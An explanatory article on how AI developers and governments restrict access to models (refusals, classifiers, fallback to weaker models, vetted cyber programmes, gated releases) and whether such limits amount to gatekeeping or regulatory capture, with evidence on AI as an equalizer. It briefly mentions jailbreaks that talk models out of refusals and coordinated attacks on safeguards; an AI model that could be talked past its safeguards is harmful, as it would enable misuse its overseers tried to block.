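# AI safety restrictions seen as gatekeeping, and the legitimacy of safety

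## How access to AI is restricted, and by whom

Most people who use a powerful AI model reach it on its developer's computers, through a chat window or through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. The developer can therefore check each request, decline to answer it, or limit the user's account. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use this control to limit who may use their most capable models and for what. In 2026 the US government began to take part in some of these decisions. Such a limit is a safety restriction if those who impose it say it is meant to prevent harm. Critics call many safety restrictions gatekeeping, meaning that they serve whoever controls access, or that whoever controls access has no right to do so.

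A developer can also give up control of a model by publishing its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make up most of the model. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model, called an open-weight model, and its developer has little practical say over how people use it.

### Why a general-purpose model poses the problem

A general-purpose model has no single use that a developer could simply allow or forbid. Its abilities are dual-use, meaning the same skill serves both harmless and harmful ends. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, the company expected it to help people write prose and code, but feared it would also help people fake news stories or impersonate others by email. All of these uses depend on fluent writing. Similarly, a model that can explain an essay question to a student can also write the essay for one who wants to cheat.

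Computer security is the sharpest case because researchers and criminals use the same methods, so a safeguard that stops criminals tends to stop researchers too. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) explains that researchers may test a server's defences by trying to break into it and seeing what an attacker could do with a flaw. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example in which a user requests a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly documented flaw. GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards refused and offered detection tools instead. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the attack code but declined to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller and more closely checked group, did try it. OpenAI had trained that variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much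 more capable, so the three levels of access differed far more in what the model was allowed to do than in what it was able to do.

### From GPT-2 to the vetted programmes of 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first released only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own report, calls this a staged release. OpenAI released larger versions as it watched for misuse, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out that November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that motivated people could replicate such a model without its help. Some researchers thought the delay wise and others dismissed it, as The Decoder recalls in *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The programmes of 2026 also limit who gets access, in addition to spacing out release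 dates. In February OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April Anthropic confined its Claude Mythos model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* reports that OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security model for vetted users only, and quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who expected Mythos to be "the first in a series". Two days after GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, and offered it only to qualified organisations. By November OpenAI had released its fourth security model of the year, and Google had its own scheme for vetted defenders, called Fairwind.

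### Limits on a single request

The most common restriction is a model's refusal to carry out all or part of a request. Some refusals come from the model's training, and others from the developer's hidden instructions. Users can sometimes talk a model out of either kind of refusal, a workaround known as a jailbreak. Developers therefore add classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller automated systems that detect when a user requests a safeguarded task or the model produces harmful output.

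Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how the company restricts requests to two of its public models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Classifiers check everything the model reads, including requests, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. A flagged request usually falls back to a weaker model. On Opus 5.5, a request to generate an attack program goes to the older Opus 4.8, and a sensitive question in virology or toxicology goes to Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the flagged request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation.

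If a system switched to a weaker model without notice, people would get worse answers and not know why. When OpenAI began rerouting suspected security requests to its older GPT-5.2, only the latest test version of its command-line coding tool told users, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. In the same document, OpenAI promised to add the message to all its other software within days. Until then, people using that other software could have received the weaker model's answers without knowing it.

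OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their classifiers flag innocent users, who can reword the request, report the error, or apply for verification. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of a further check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation, and it directs users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake to support. Users can still be charged for a mistaken block, because Anthropic bills for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those its biology classifier causes. Anthropic says that billing disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that false alarms are rarest in the categories it bills for.

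### Limits on the person

When a developer cannot tell from a request whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, it can try to find out who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as a move from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It promised "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

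The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review and malware analysis, and Daybreak Red covers simulated attacks and advanced research into flaws. Under OpenAI's current rules, individuals may apply only for Blue, although a few hold Red by exception. Only Red reduces refusals on the programme's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A freelance researcher who passes every check therefore gets looser safeguards on older models, but needs an approved organisation to get them on the latest ones.

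These rules do not fit easily with the April promise. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and intended use, which the applicant can document, but it also uses its own judgement to assess the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. The rules describe no way to appeal a rejection. On the other hand, a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval, so access does not depend on money alone.

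OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Customers had to do legitimate research of clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and be able to confine the model to approved users in secure systems. A small laboratory without a compliance department would have struggled to meet the last two conditions. In September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, which removed the limit by country but still restricted access by type of applicant.

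### Limits on the model itself

Vetted users can get looser safeguards on a model that is open to everyone, whereas a gated release limits the model itself to a selected group. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and released it first to a few customers within Daybreak Red. The case for caution was far more concrete than with GPT-2. Shao reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers.

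Gated release also shuts out people with no interest in attack or defence. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model, and then an agent based on Claude Mythos, disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* points out that other researchers could not reproduce either run because neither system was open to the public. One of those researchers later obtained a disproof with a publicly available model. Some restrictions are also invisible to outsiders, who cannot apply for access to a model the developer has not announced. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think it safe to release their companies' most capable internal models, and that some of the debate concerns keeping future ones for internal use only.

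Developers can have reasons other than safety for limiting a release. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that computing power is so scarce that each new user of a frontier model displaces another, and that developers would have to ration access even if no one misused the models. Outsiders can find it hard to tell this rationing from a safety restriction.

Developers have the same mixture of motives when they stop customers from building rival models. Their terms of use can forbid it, and they particularly target distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic also uses technical restrictions. It blocks attempts to extract its models' internal reasoning, without passing them to another model, and it sends some requests about developing frontier language models from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. It offers verification programmes for security and biology but mentions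 none for these two categories. Distillation can copy dangerous abilities without the developer's safeguards. It also threatens revenue, since a developer whose model can be copied within six months has, as Leicht notes, only those six months to recover its costs. Public safety and the developer's commercial interest are harder to separate in this case than in any other restriction discussed here.

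These restrictions all depend on the developer's decision not to publish the model's weights. Classifiers and identity checks work because the model stays on the developer's servers. Someone with the weights can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing. Withholding the weights also excludes people who want to study the model closely, adapt it or run it privately, and the case for publication rests largely on their interests. A developer can publish withheld weights later, but it cannot recall them once thousands of people have copied them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion first and meant to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

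| Restriction | Who decides | Whom it excludes | Can they see it? | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or classifier block | Developer | Anyone whose request looks harmful | Usually, from the refusal or a notice | Reword, report the error, seek verification |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Developer | The same people, in part | Only if the product shows a notice | Edit the request and switch back |
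| Identity check or vetted-user programme | Developer | People without the right documents, purpose or employer | Yes, though not always the reason | Apply again, or join an approved organisation |
| Gated release | Developer, sometimes with a government | Everyone outside the chosen group | Yes, unless the model is secret | Wait for the developer to widen access |
| Ban on building rival models | Developer | Competitors and some AI researchers | Yes, in the terms or as a block | Very little |
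| Government review or export control | Government | Unapproved customers or foreign nationals | Yes, once someone announces it | Wait for the government to relent |
| Unpublished weights | Developer | People who would run, study or modify the model themselves | Yes | The developer can publish later |

### Deciders other than the developer

In most of these cases the company that writes the rule also applies it and hears the complaints. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes release as broadly up to the companies. It describes the European Union's AI Act as the most comprehensive set of measures. The Act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Whether a model falls into this class depends mainly on the amount of computation involved, but the European Commission can also add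 models because of their capabilities.

In June 2026 US President Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials may vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. Later that month, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners that the administration had approved. The company complied, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The restriction lasted only weeks, and the general release came in July. Earlier in June, a separate directive had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, regardless of what they intended to do with them. Leicht expects governments that have such powers to use them for trade and diplomacy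 as well as security.

A third option is to let someone with no stake in the model decide who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who receives early access, partly because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing theirs if they published unflattering results. Microsoft has tried something similar on a small scale. Its *When AI Meets Biology* explains that researchers who want the sensitive data and methods from a study on AI and biology apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The nonprofit controls access only to one study's materials, which are much smaller and less lucrative than a frontier model.

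## What the charge of gatekeeping claims

Anyone who limits access to an AI model, such as a developer, a government or a committee, can be accused of gatekeeping. The accusation can involve three separate claims. The motive claim is that safety is a pretext for gaining an advantage. The effect claim is that the restriction entrenches those who already have access or a strong market position, whatever anyone intended. The authority claim is that nobody gave the restrictor the right to decide. Critics often fail to distinguish these claims, and so do the people who answer them. For example, a company that proves its sincerity has answered only the motive claim.

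### How the three claims come apart

Suppose a large developer lobbies for an expensive safety test because it hopes to ruin smaller rivals. After hearings, the legislature rewrites the proposal and passes a test that every rival can afford. The developer's motive was as bad as its critics thought, but the rule doesn't protect any company from competition, and the legislature had the right to pass it.

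The American rules for approving new medicines may favour established companies without being intended to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that a rule can improve health on balance and still weaken competition. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, and large, established companies can afford this far more easily than small innovators. That would be true even if Congress had acted within its powers and thought only of patients.

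Finally, a developer might block all questions about a family of viruses because it fears a biological attack, and lose customers to rivals that answer them. It would have no hidden motive and gain no advantage, but a virologist in Nairobi could still ask who gave a company in San Francisco the right to decide what she may look up.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Internal documents that discuss rivals more than harm; exemptions that happen to fit the proposer's own products | The restrictor keeps the limit when it loses money by it, and accepts the same limit on itself |
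| Effect | Newcomers leave or stop arriving after the rule, and not in similar markets without it | Newcomers comply cheaply and keep arriving |
| Authority | No law or consent covers the decision, and those affected cannot contest it | An elected body granted the power, and someone independent can overturn its use |

The motive claim is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because the documents are private and people often have several motives at once. Polls can show how many people distrust AI companies' motives, but not what those motives are. The effect claim requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. The authority claim is only partly factual. A lawyer can look up whether a statute grants a power, but whether the statute is enough to justify using that power is a moral and political question.

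### Why an industry might want regulation

The idea that businesses may welcome regulation owes much to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil. By his figures, it cost the country at least $5 billion a year, although half that sum in cash would have suited the industry equally well. He argued that the refiners had not requested cash because every new refinery would have claimed a share of it, whereas a quota kept the benefit among existing firms. He proposed that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. Voters let this happen because each loses too little to bother finding out about it, while the industry stands to gain enough to pay for campaigns.

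Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul business, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, and where the roads were better. Together, these factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The pattern suggests that interests influenced the rules, but a conscientious official would also have considered road quality.

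Stigler also found that regulation can favor an industry's smaller firms, a finding missing from the popular version of the theory, in which the biggest company writes the rules. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler's explanation was that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. An industry can therefore gain from a rule that does little for its leading company, so evidence against "the AI industry" is not automatically evidence against Anthropic or OpenAI.

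Bruce Yandle came to a related theory as a government economist in the 1970s. His job was to review costly regulations, and he found that some of the businesses bearing the expense were afraid he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared this with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the legal bars have to close. He thought such alliances do best when the public is already worried about a problem the rule appears to address.

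An AI company can be both Baptist and bootlegger, since it can fear a cyberattack and also profit from a rule meant to prevent one. The theory helps explain why a rule passes, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good, because the bootlegger's profit does not make the Baptist insincere or Sunday drinking harmless. Yandle called the idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

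### What counts as capture

Stigler's article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although he never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article. The first is overclaiming, and the main example is Stigler's most famous line.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as an industry knowingly and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove this, a critic has to define the public interest in terms that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Capture in this sense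 combines the motive claim with the effect claim and adds a causal link between them. It does not require the authority claim, since a regulator with a perfect legal mandate can still fall under an industry's influence.

Showing only that someone benefits from a rule does not meet this standard, because almost every regulation moves money from some people to others. An incriminating letter does not meet it either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, writing that it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to side with the railways. An email in which an AI executive hoped for helpful rules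 would be equally limited as evidence.

They also separate capture by degree. Under weak capture, an industry has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off than it would be without the rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. Evidence of some capture therefore doesn't prove that a restriction should be removed. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older picture, in which powerful firms always buy their regulators. They also describe corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, the opposite of the direction Stigler stressed.

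Elite capture is a wider idea, in which a well-placed few take a benefit or decision meant for the public. They need not belong to the regulated industry or work through a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, among others, and that a central AI regulator would have to contend with these entrenched groups as well as with AI companies. If lawyers persuaded the regulator to ban safe and useful AI legal advice, they would be the elite that captured the rule, and the AI industry would lose.

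Most restrictions that developers impose on their own models involve no regulator. For example, OpenAI requires security researchers to belong to an approved organisation to get the loosest safeguards. This is a company rule, so any fault in it would not be regulatory capture. It could still produce elite capture if well-connected institutions got the places while equally able freelancers did not. Or it could be a mere restriction, which excludes some people for a good enough reason and enriches nobody unfairly. The rule shuts people out in both cases.

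### Medicines, licences and a rule with two sponsors

A prescription requirement also shuts people out. Patients cannot buy the medicine without seeing a doctor, who earns money from the visit. To establish capture, a critic would have to show that the public would be better off if pharmacies sold the drug without a prescription, and that doctors' lobbying had prevented this. The answer will differ from drug to drug. Careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, which is a much better reason to require a prescription than any for a mild skin cream. The authority claim is weak here, because such requirements normally rest on laws passed by elected legislatures. Carpenter and Moss's book reports industry influence at the agency that approves American medicines but judges capture there to be far from complete.

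Occupational licensing looks more suspicious, since members of a trade often ask for it. A licence can protect patients from quacks and also protect physicians from competition. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier where it had more members and where more of them lived in large cities, which makes it easier to organise. He checked this for eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. Fewer than half of the relationships were statistically significant, but all of the significant ones were in the direction he predicted. The two factors explained a third of the variation for veterinarians and less than 1% for embalmers. He conceded that the results were "not robust". He also found that licensed professions earned more than unlicensed ones, but he assumed they had already earned more before licensing, so the gap is not evidence that licences raised their pay.

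In both of these examples, the rule's motive is hard to separate from its content. To separate them, suppose the leading AI company publishes a draft law saying that nobody may release a model trained with more than a certain amount of computation until an independent auditor has tested it. The next day, a consumer group publishes the same draft, word for word. Whichever draft became law, the same legislature would have passed it, and it would cost newcomers the same and prevent the same harm. The effect and authority claims must therefore be equally true or false of both drafts, and only the motive claim can differ.

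The proposer's identity still has some value as evidence. A reader who has not yet studied the draft can estimate how much more likely the company would be to propose it if it were harmful on balance than if it were beneficial, then multiply the odds of harm by that ratio. Say the reader first thinks there is one chance in four that such a law is harmful, which is odds of 1 to 3. If the company is twice as likely to propose a harmful law as a beneficial one, the odds become 2 to 3, or a 40% chance. If the consumer group is half as likely to back a harmful law as a beneficial one, its support brings the odds back to 1 to 3. That support would not correct the odds in this way if the company had paid the group or written its draft. These numbers are invented, but they show why a proposer's interest in a law should raise suspicion without settling whether the law is harmful.

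Readers who know what a required audit costs and how many newcomers could afford it learn little more from knowing who drafted the rule. Who drafted it matters most when outsiders cannot check for themselves, for instance when a company chose the computation threshold using private data about its own models, or when the law leaves details for later and the company will help settle them. A proposal that clearly costs its proposer money deserves more trust. But a company's willingness to be bound by its own rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fixed cost that is trivial for a market leader can ruin a start-up.

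### What research on AI policy has found

AI has several features that make capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names rapid change, concentrated resources and the gap between what companies and regulators know. Officials who recognise that they know too little turn for help to the companies they are supposed to regulate. These are reasons to look for capture, but the studies that have looked mostly report something other than large developers using safety rules to keep out small ones.

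For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. In 15 of the interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider. Most did not think American policy on these models was already captured. The interviews date from early 2024, when there was little American AI regulation to capture, so they are better evidence of what experts worried about than of what has happened since. The experts also named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it is to meet Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, defining the public interest.

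The fight over California's SB 1047 fits the fear of weak rules. The bill would have required documentation and review from the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the tech industry opposed it as hard as they could. That counts against the belief that incumbents generally want safety rules, but it does not refute Stigler, because a firm that seeks rules to burden its rivals would also fight a rule that mainly burdens itself.

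Companies can also use safety work to fend off regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines techniques that companies present as protecting privacy, fairness or safety, and argues that these also serve to influence the law. On this account safety is still a pretext, but the company wants to reduce oversight of itself rather than increase restrictions on others. A critic who makes the motive claim should therefore say which advantage they think the company is seeking.

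In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they class as mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. The most common accompanying justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The paper also lists, among the industry's tactics, the claim that regulation unfairly keeps people from using AI products, which is very close to the gatekeeping charge. The count shows what journalists reported and how the researchers classified it, but as Birhane and colleagues state, it does not measure how much capture there is. An argument's usefulness to companies does not refute it, just as Anthropic's interests do not refute its warnings.

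*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one channel of influence more directly, analysing 2,664 public comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US agencies about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were swamping regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of capture through public comments alone. However, comments are the most visible way to influence an agency, and a company with something to hide would be more likely to use a private meeting.

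### Huang, Amodei and the interests on both sides

The best-known accuser is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, a reporter asked him about a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could replace up to half of entry-level office jobs. Huang replied that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He added that companies that want AI to be safe should develop it openly rather than ask people to trust work done "in a dark room".

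Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard for all developers, including Anthropic. In the remarks Nolan quotes, Huang cites no statement by Amodei to support his version, so Anthropic's denial is the better supported account of what Amodei had said. The denial does not settle the effect claim, because a transparency standard that covers everyone could still burden small developers more, depending on what it required and whether it exempted them. It also does not answer Huang's complaint about the dark room, which concerns whether outsiders can check a developer's word.

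Amodei was angrier that July, when he told a podcast that the accusation was "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Nvidia responded that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation" and make AI less safe and less democratic (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this alleges an attempt at capture. Nvidia named no rule that Anthropic had bent. Anthropic said it stood by its support for "strong and balanced export controls".

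On export controls, the motive test applies to both Nvidia and Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips and loses customers when exports are limited. It also stands to gain when more people build and run AI models, whoever made them, so it has a reason to favour open models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from controls that deprive them of chips. In the same interview Amodei called for "more people willing to go against their interest", but neither he nor Huang was doing so on this issue.

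In July 2026 Huang returned to the subject, saying in an interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* that some companies "hope that the government would be helpful in creating regulations to their advantage". He did not name them. By then the Trump administration, with which he had good relations, had allowed Nvidia to resume selling some AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department was investigating possible violations of the export rules on other chips. If Nvidia's lobbying had loosened those rules at the public's expense, that would be corrosive capture. Huang's good relations with the administration do not prove that this happened, just as Anthropic's support for regulation does not prove the kind of capture he suspects. Nvidia's interests are also mixed, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both major customers.

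Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests. But an accuser's self-interest, like a proposer's, is weak evidence, because a self-interested person, Huang included, can still be right. The accusation also has to fit whoever made the decision. The US government imposed the June 2026 limits on who could use Anthropic's Fable 5, so a theory about Amodei's motives would not by itself explain them.

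### The hard case: agreeing to slow down

In 2026 leading developers discussed limiting how fast they would improve their models, in addition to restricting users. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and strengthen its safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that six days later four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies under antitrust law, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

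The plaintiffs mainly make an effect claim, that subscribers get less for their money if the chief rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them. This resembles a cartel limiting output more than it resembles Stigler's control of entry, and the argument would hold even if every executive sincerely feared the technology. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate. The dispute therefore centers on who has the authority to set a limit, since the plaintiffs would accept one from the government that they reject from the companies. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, added a motive claim when he condemned "private self-serving agreements", though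 he also acknowledged the danger, saying that AI could "kill us all".

The companies' wish for an agreement is weak evidence of their motives. The suit cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several leading developers, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A developer that honestly wanted to slow down would fear losing ground to the others and ask them to slow down too, but members of a cartel would make the same request. How the companies used the extra time, and whether they let outsiders check their compliance, would be better evidence.

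In a more specific proposal on 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Such a limit differs from most of the rules Stigler described because it binds the leaders first. Developers further behind could keep improving until they reached it. To pass it and overtake the leaders, they would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate, which might be easier for a company with a large safety staff. Whether the plan entrenched insiders would depend on what counted as proof and who judged it.

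Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A rival has an obvious interest in which measure the industry adopts. But whatever Kaplan's motives, other researchers can test whether developers could game perplexity. If they could, the limit would restrain honest developers more than dishonest ones.

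A better measure would not answer the authority claim. Amodei wrote in September that it would help if the US government mediated the talks between developers "or at least" enabled them, and that the government would not need to take part. Government permission could protect the companies from antitrust suits, but they would still be setting the limit themselves, for their customers and for everyone else a more capable model might help or harm.

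## The argument that AI is an equalizer

Critics who call a restriction gatekeeping often add that it shuts out the people who need AI most. The best-known slogan for this idea came from Huang, who told VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, in June 2025 that "AI is the greatest equalizer of people the world has ever created." He reasoned that Nvidia keeps making computing cheaper, which opens AI to both startups and nations (Adamson and Chan, 2025, *Nvidia chief calls AI ‘the greatest equalizer’*). Critics of his claim replied that only the richest companies and governments can pay for the chips, energy and engineers behind the most powerful systems.

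Cheaper computing does not by itself make a case against safety restrictions. To turn Huang's slogan into one, a critic needs three premises:

1. AI helps people with less skill, money or standing the most.
2. Safety restrictions fall hardest on those same people.
3. The safety gained does not outweigh that loss.

Therefore the restrictions are unjust.

The argument does not depend on anyone's motives. The three disadvantages in its first premise do not always go together. A freelance security researcher can be highly skilled but have no institution behind her, while a wealthy student at a famous university may have little skill. Most of the research concerns skill.

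### Who gains most from AI

The most direct test, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about a business in trouble, such as a cafeteria, and a report with text, a graph and a table, then wrote back with a diagnosis and a solution. A random draw decided who could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the frontier. The 520 participants in the less-educated group had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any later degree, while the other 654 had completed more than half of one.

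Without AI, the more-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group. If the scores had followed a bell curve, the average member of the more-educated group would have outscored about 71% of the less-educated group. Access to AI raised the less-educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more-educated group's by 0.834. This shrank the gap by about three quarters, to 0.139, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap narrowed in the content of the replies as well as in the writing.

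Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and immediately asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions. On this second test, the education gap was 0.200 standard deviations among people who had been given AI for the main task and 0.300 among those who had not. A clear gap had returned. It may have been smaller than it would have been without AI, but the difference between 0.200 and 0.300 could easily be chance. Neither figure is directly comparable with the earlier 0.139, because the two tests measured different things.

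Less-educated participants kept part of their gain, scoring 0.171 standard deviations higher on the second test than similar people who had never had the assistant. Effort seems to have mattered. Among participants who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent a long time on the task later scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher than those who hurried. Participants chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the whole difference.

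This is good evidence for a limited version of the first premise. While people have AI, their education makes much less difference to how well they do on a self-contained written task. But the experiment measured scores, not pay or promotion, and it gave everyone in the AI group a free assistant and a short tutorial.

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of people doing jobs ranging from legal work to taxi driving. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven of them and widened it in three.

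One of those three took place among small-business owners in Kenya, who are closer than most experimental subjects to the people Huang's slogan is about. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 entrepreneurs for five months and gave a random selection of them a business assistant built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The journal version reports no clear effect on average revenue or profit. The assistant made owners who were already doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who were already doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups differed in which advice they acted on, but did not seem to differ in what they asked or in the advice they got.

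*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) found a similar split in a debating contest among 142 Spanish university students in spring 2023. After a first round without AI, half of the students received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and could use it to prepare for the remaining rounds. Expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored the recordings. Among students who had done well in the first round, ChatGPT raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations. Those who had done badly gained nothing overall, although their presentations became clearer.

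The third study that contrasts with the Argentine result, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), looked at real work. Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of about 160,000 software developers up to the end of 2024. By then, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions (small self-contained blocks of code) in the United States. Among experienced American developers, that level of use was associated with a 6.2% rise in code contributions. Developers early in their careers showed no significant rise, even though newcomers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for only 27%. Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer with the same person at other times, which rules out fixed differences in talent as an explanation, but they did not assess the quality of the contributions.

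The findings may disagree because the tasks differ in how much the user still has to do after the AI answers. In Argentina, participants copied AI text in full into 64% of the replies they wrote with the assistant. A debater cannot paste an answer into a live rebuttal. A shopkeeper has to decide which of several sensible-sounding suggestions suits her shop, and a developer has to notice when the code is wrong. In the last three cases, someone who already knows more can make better use of the same answer.

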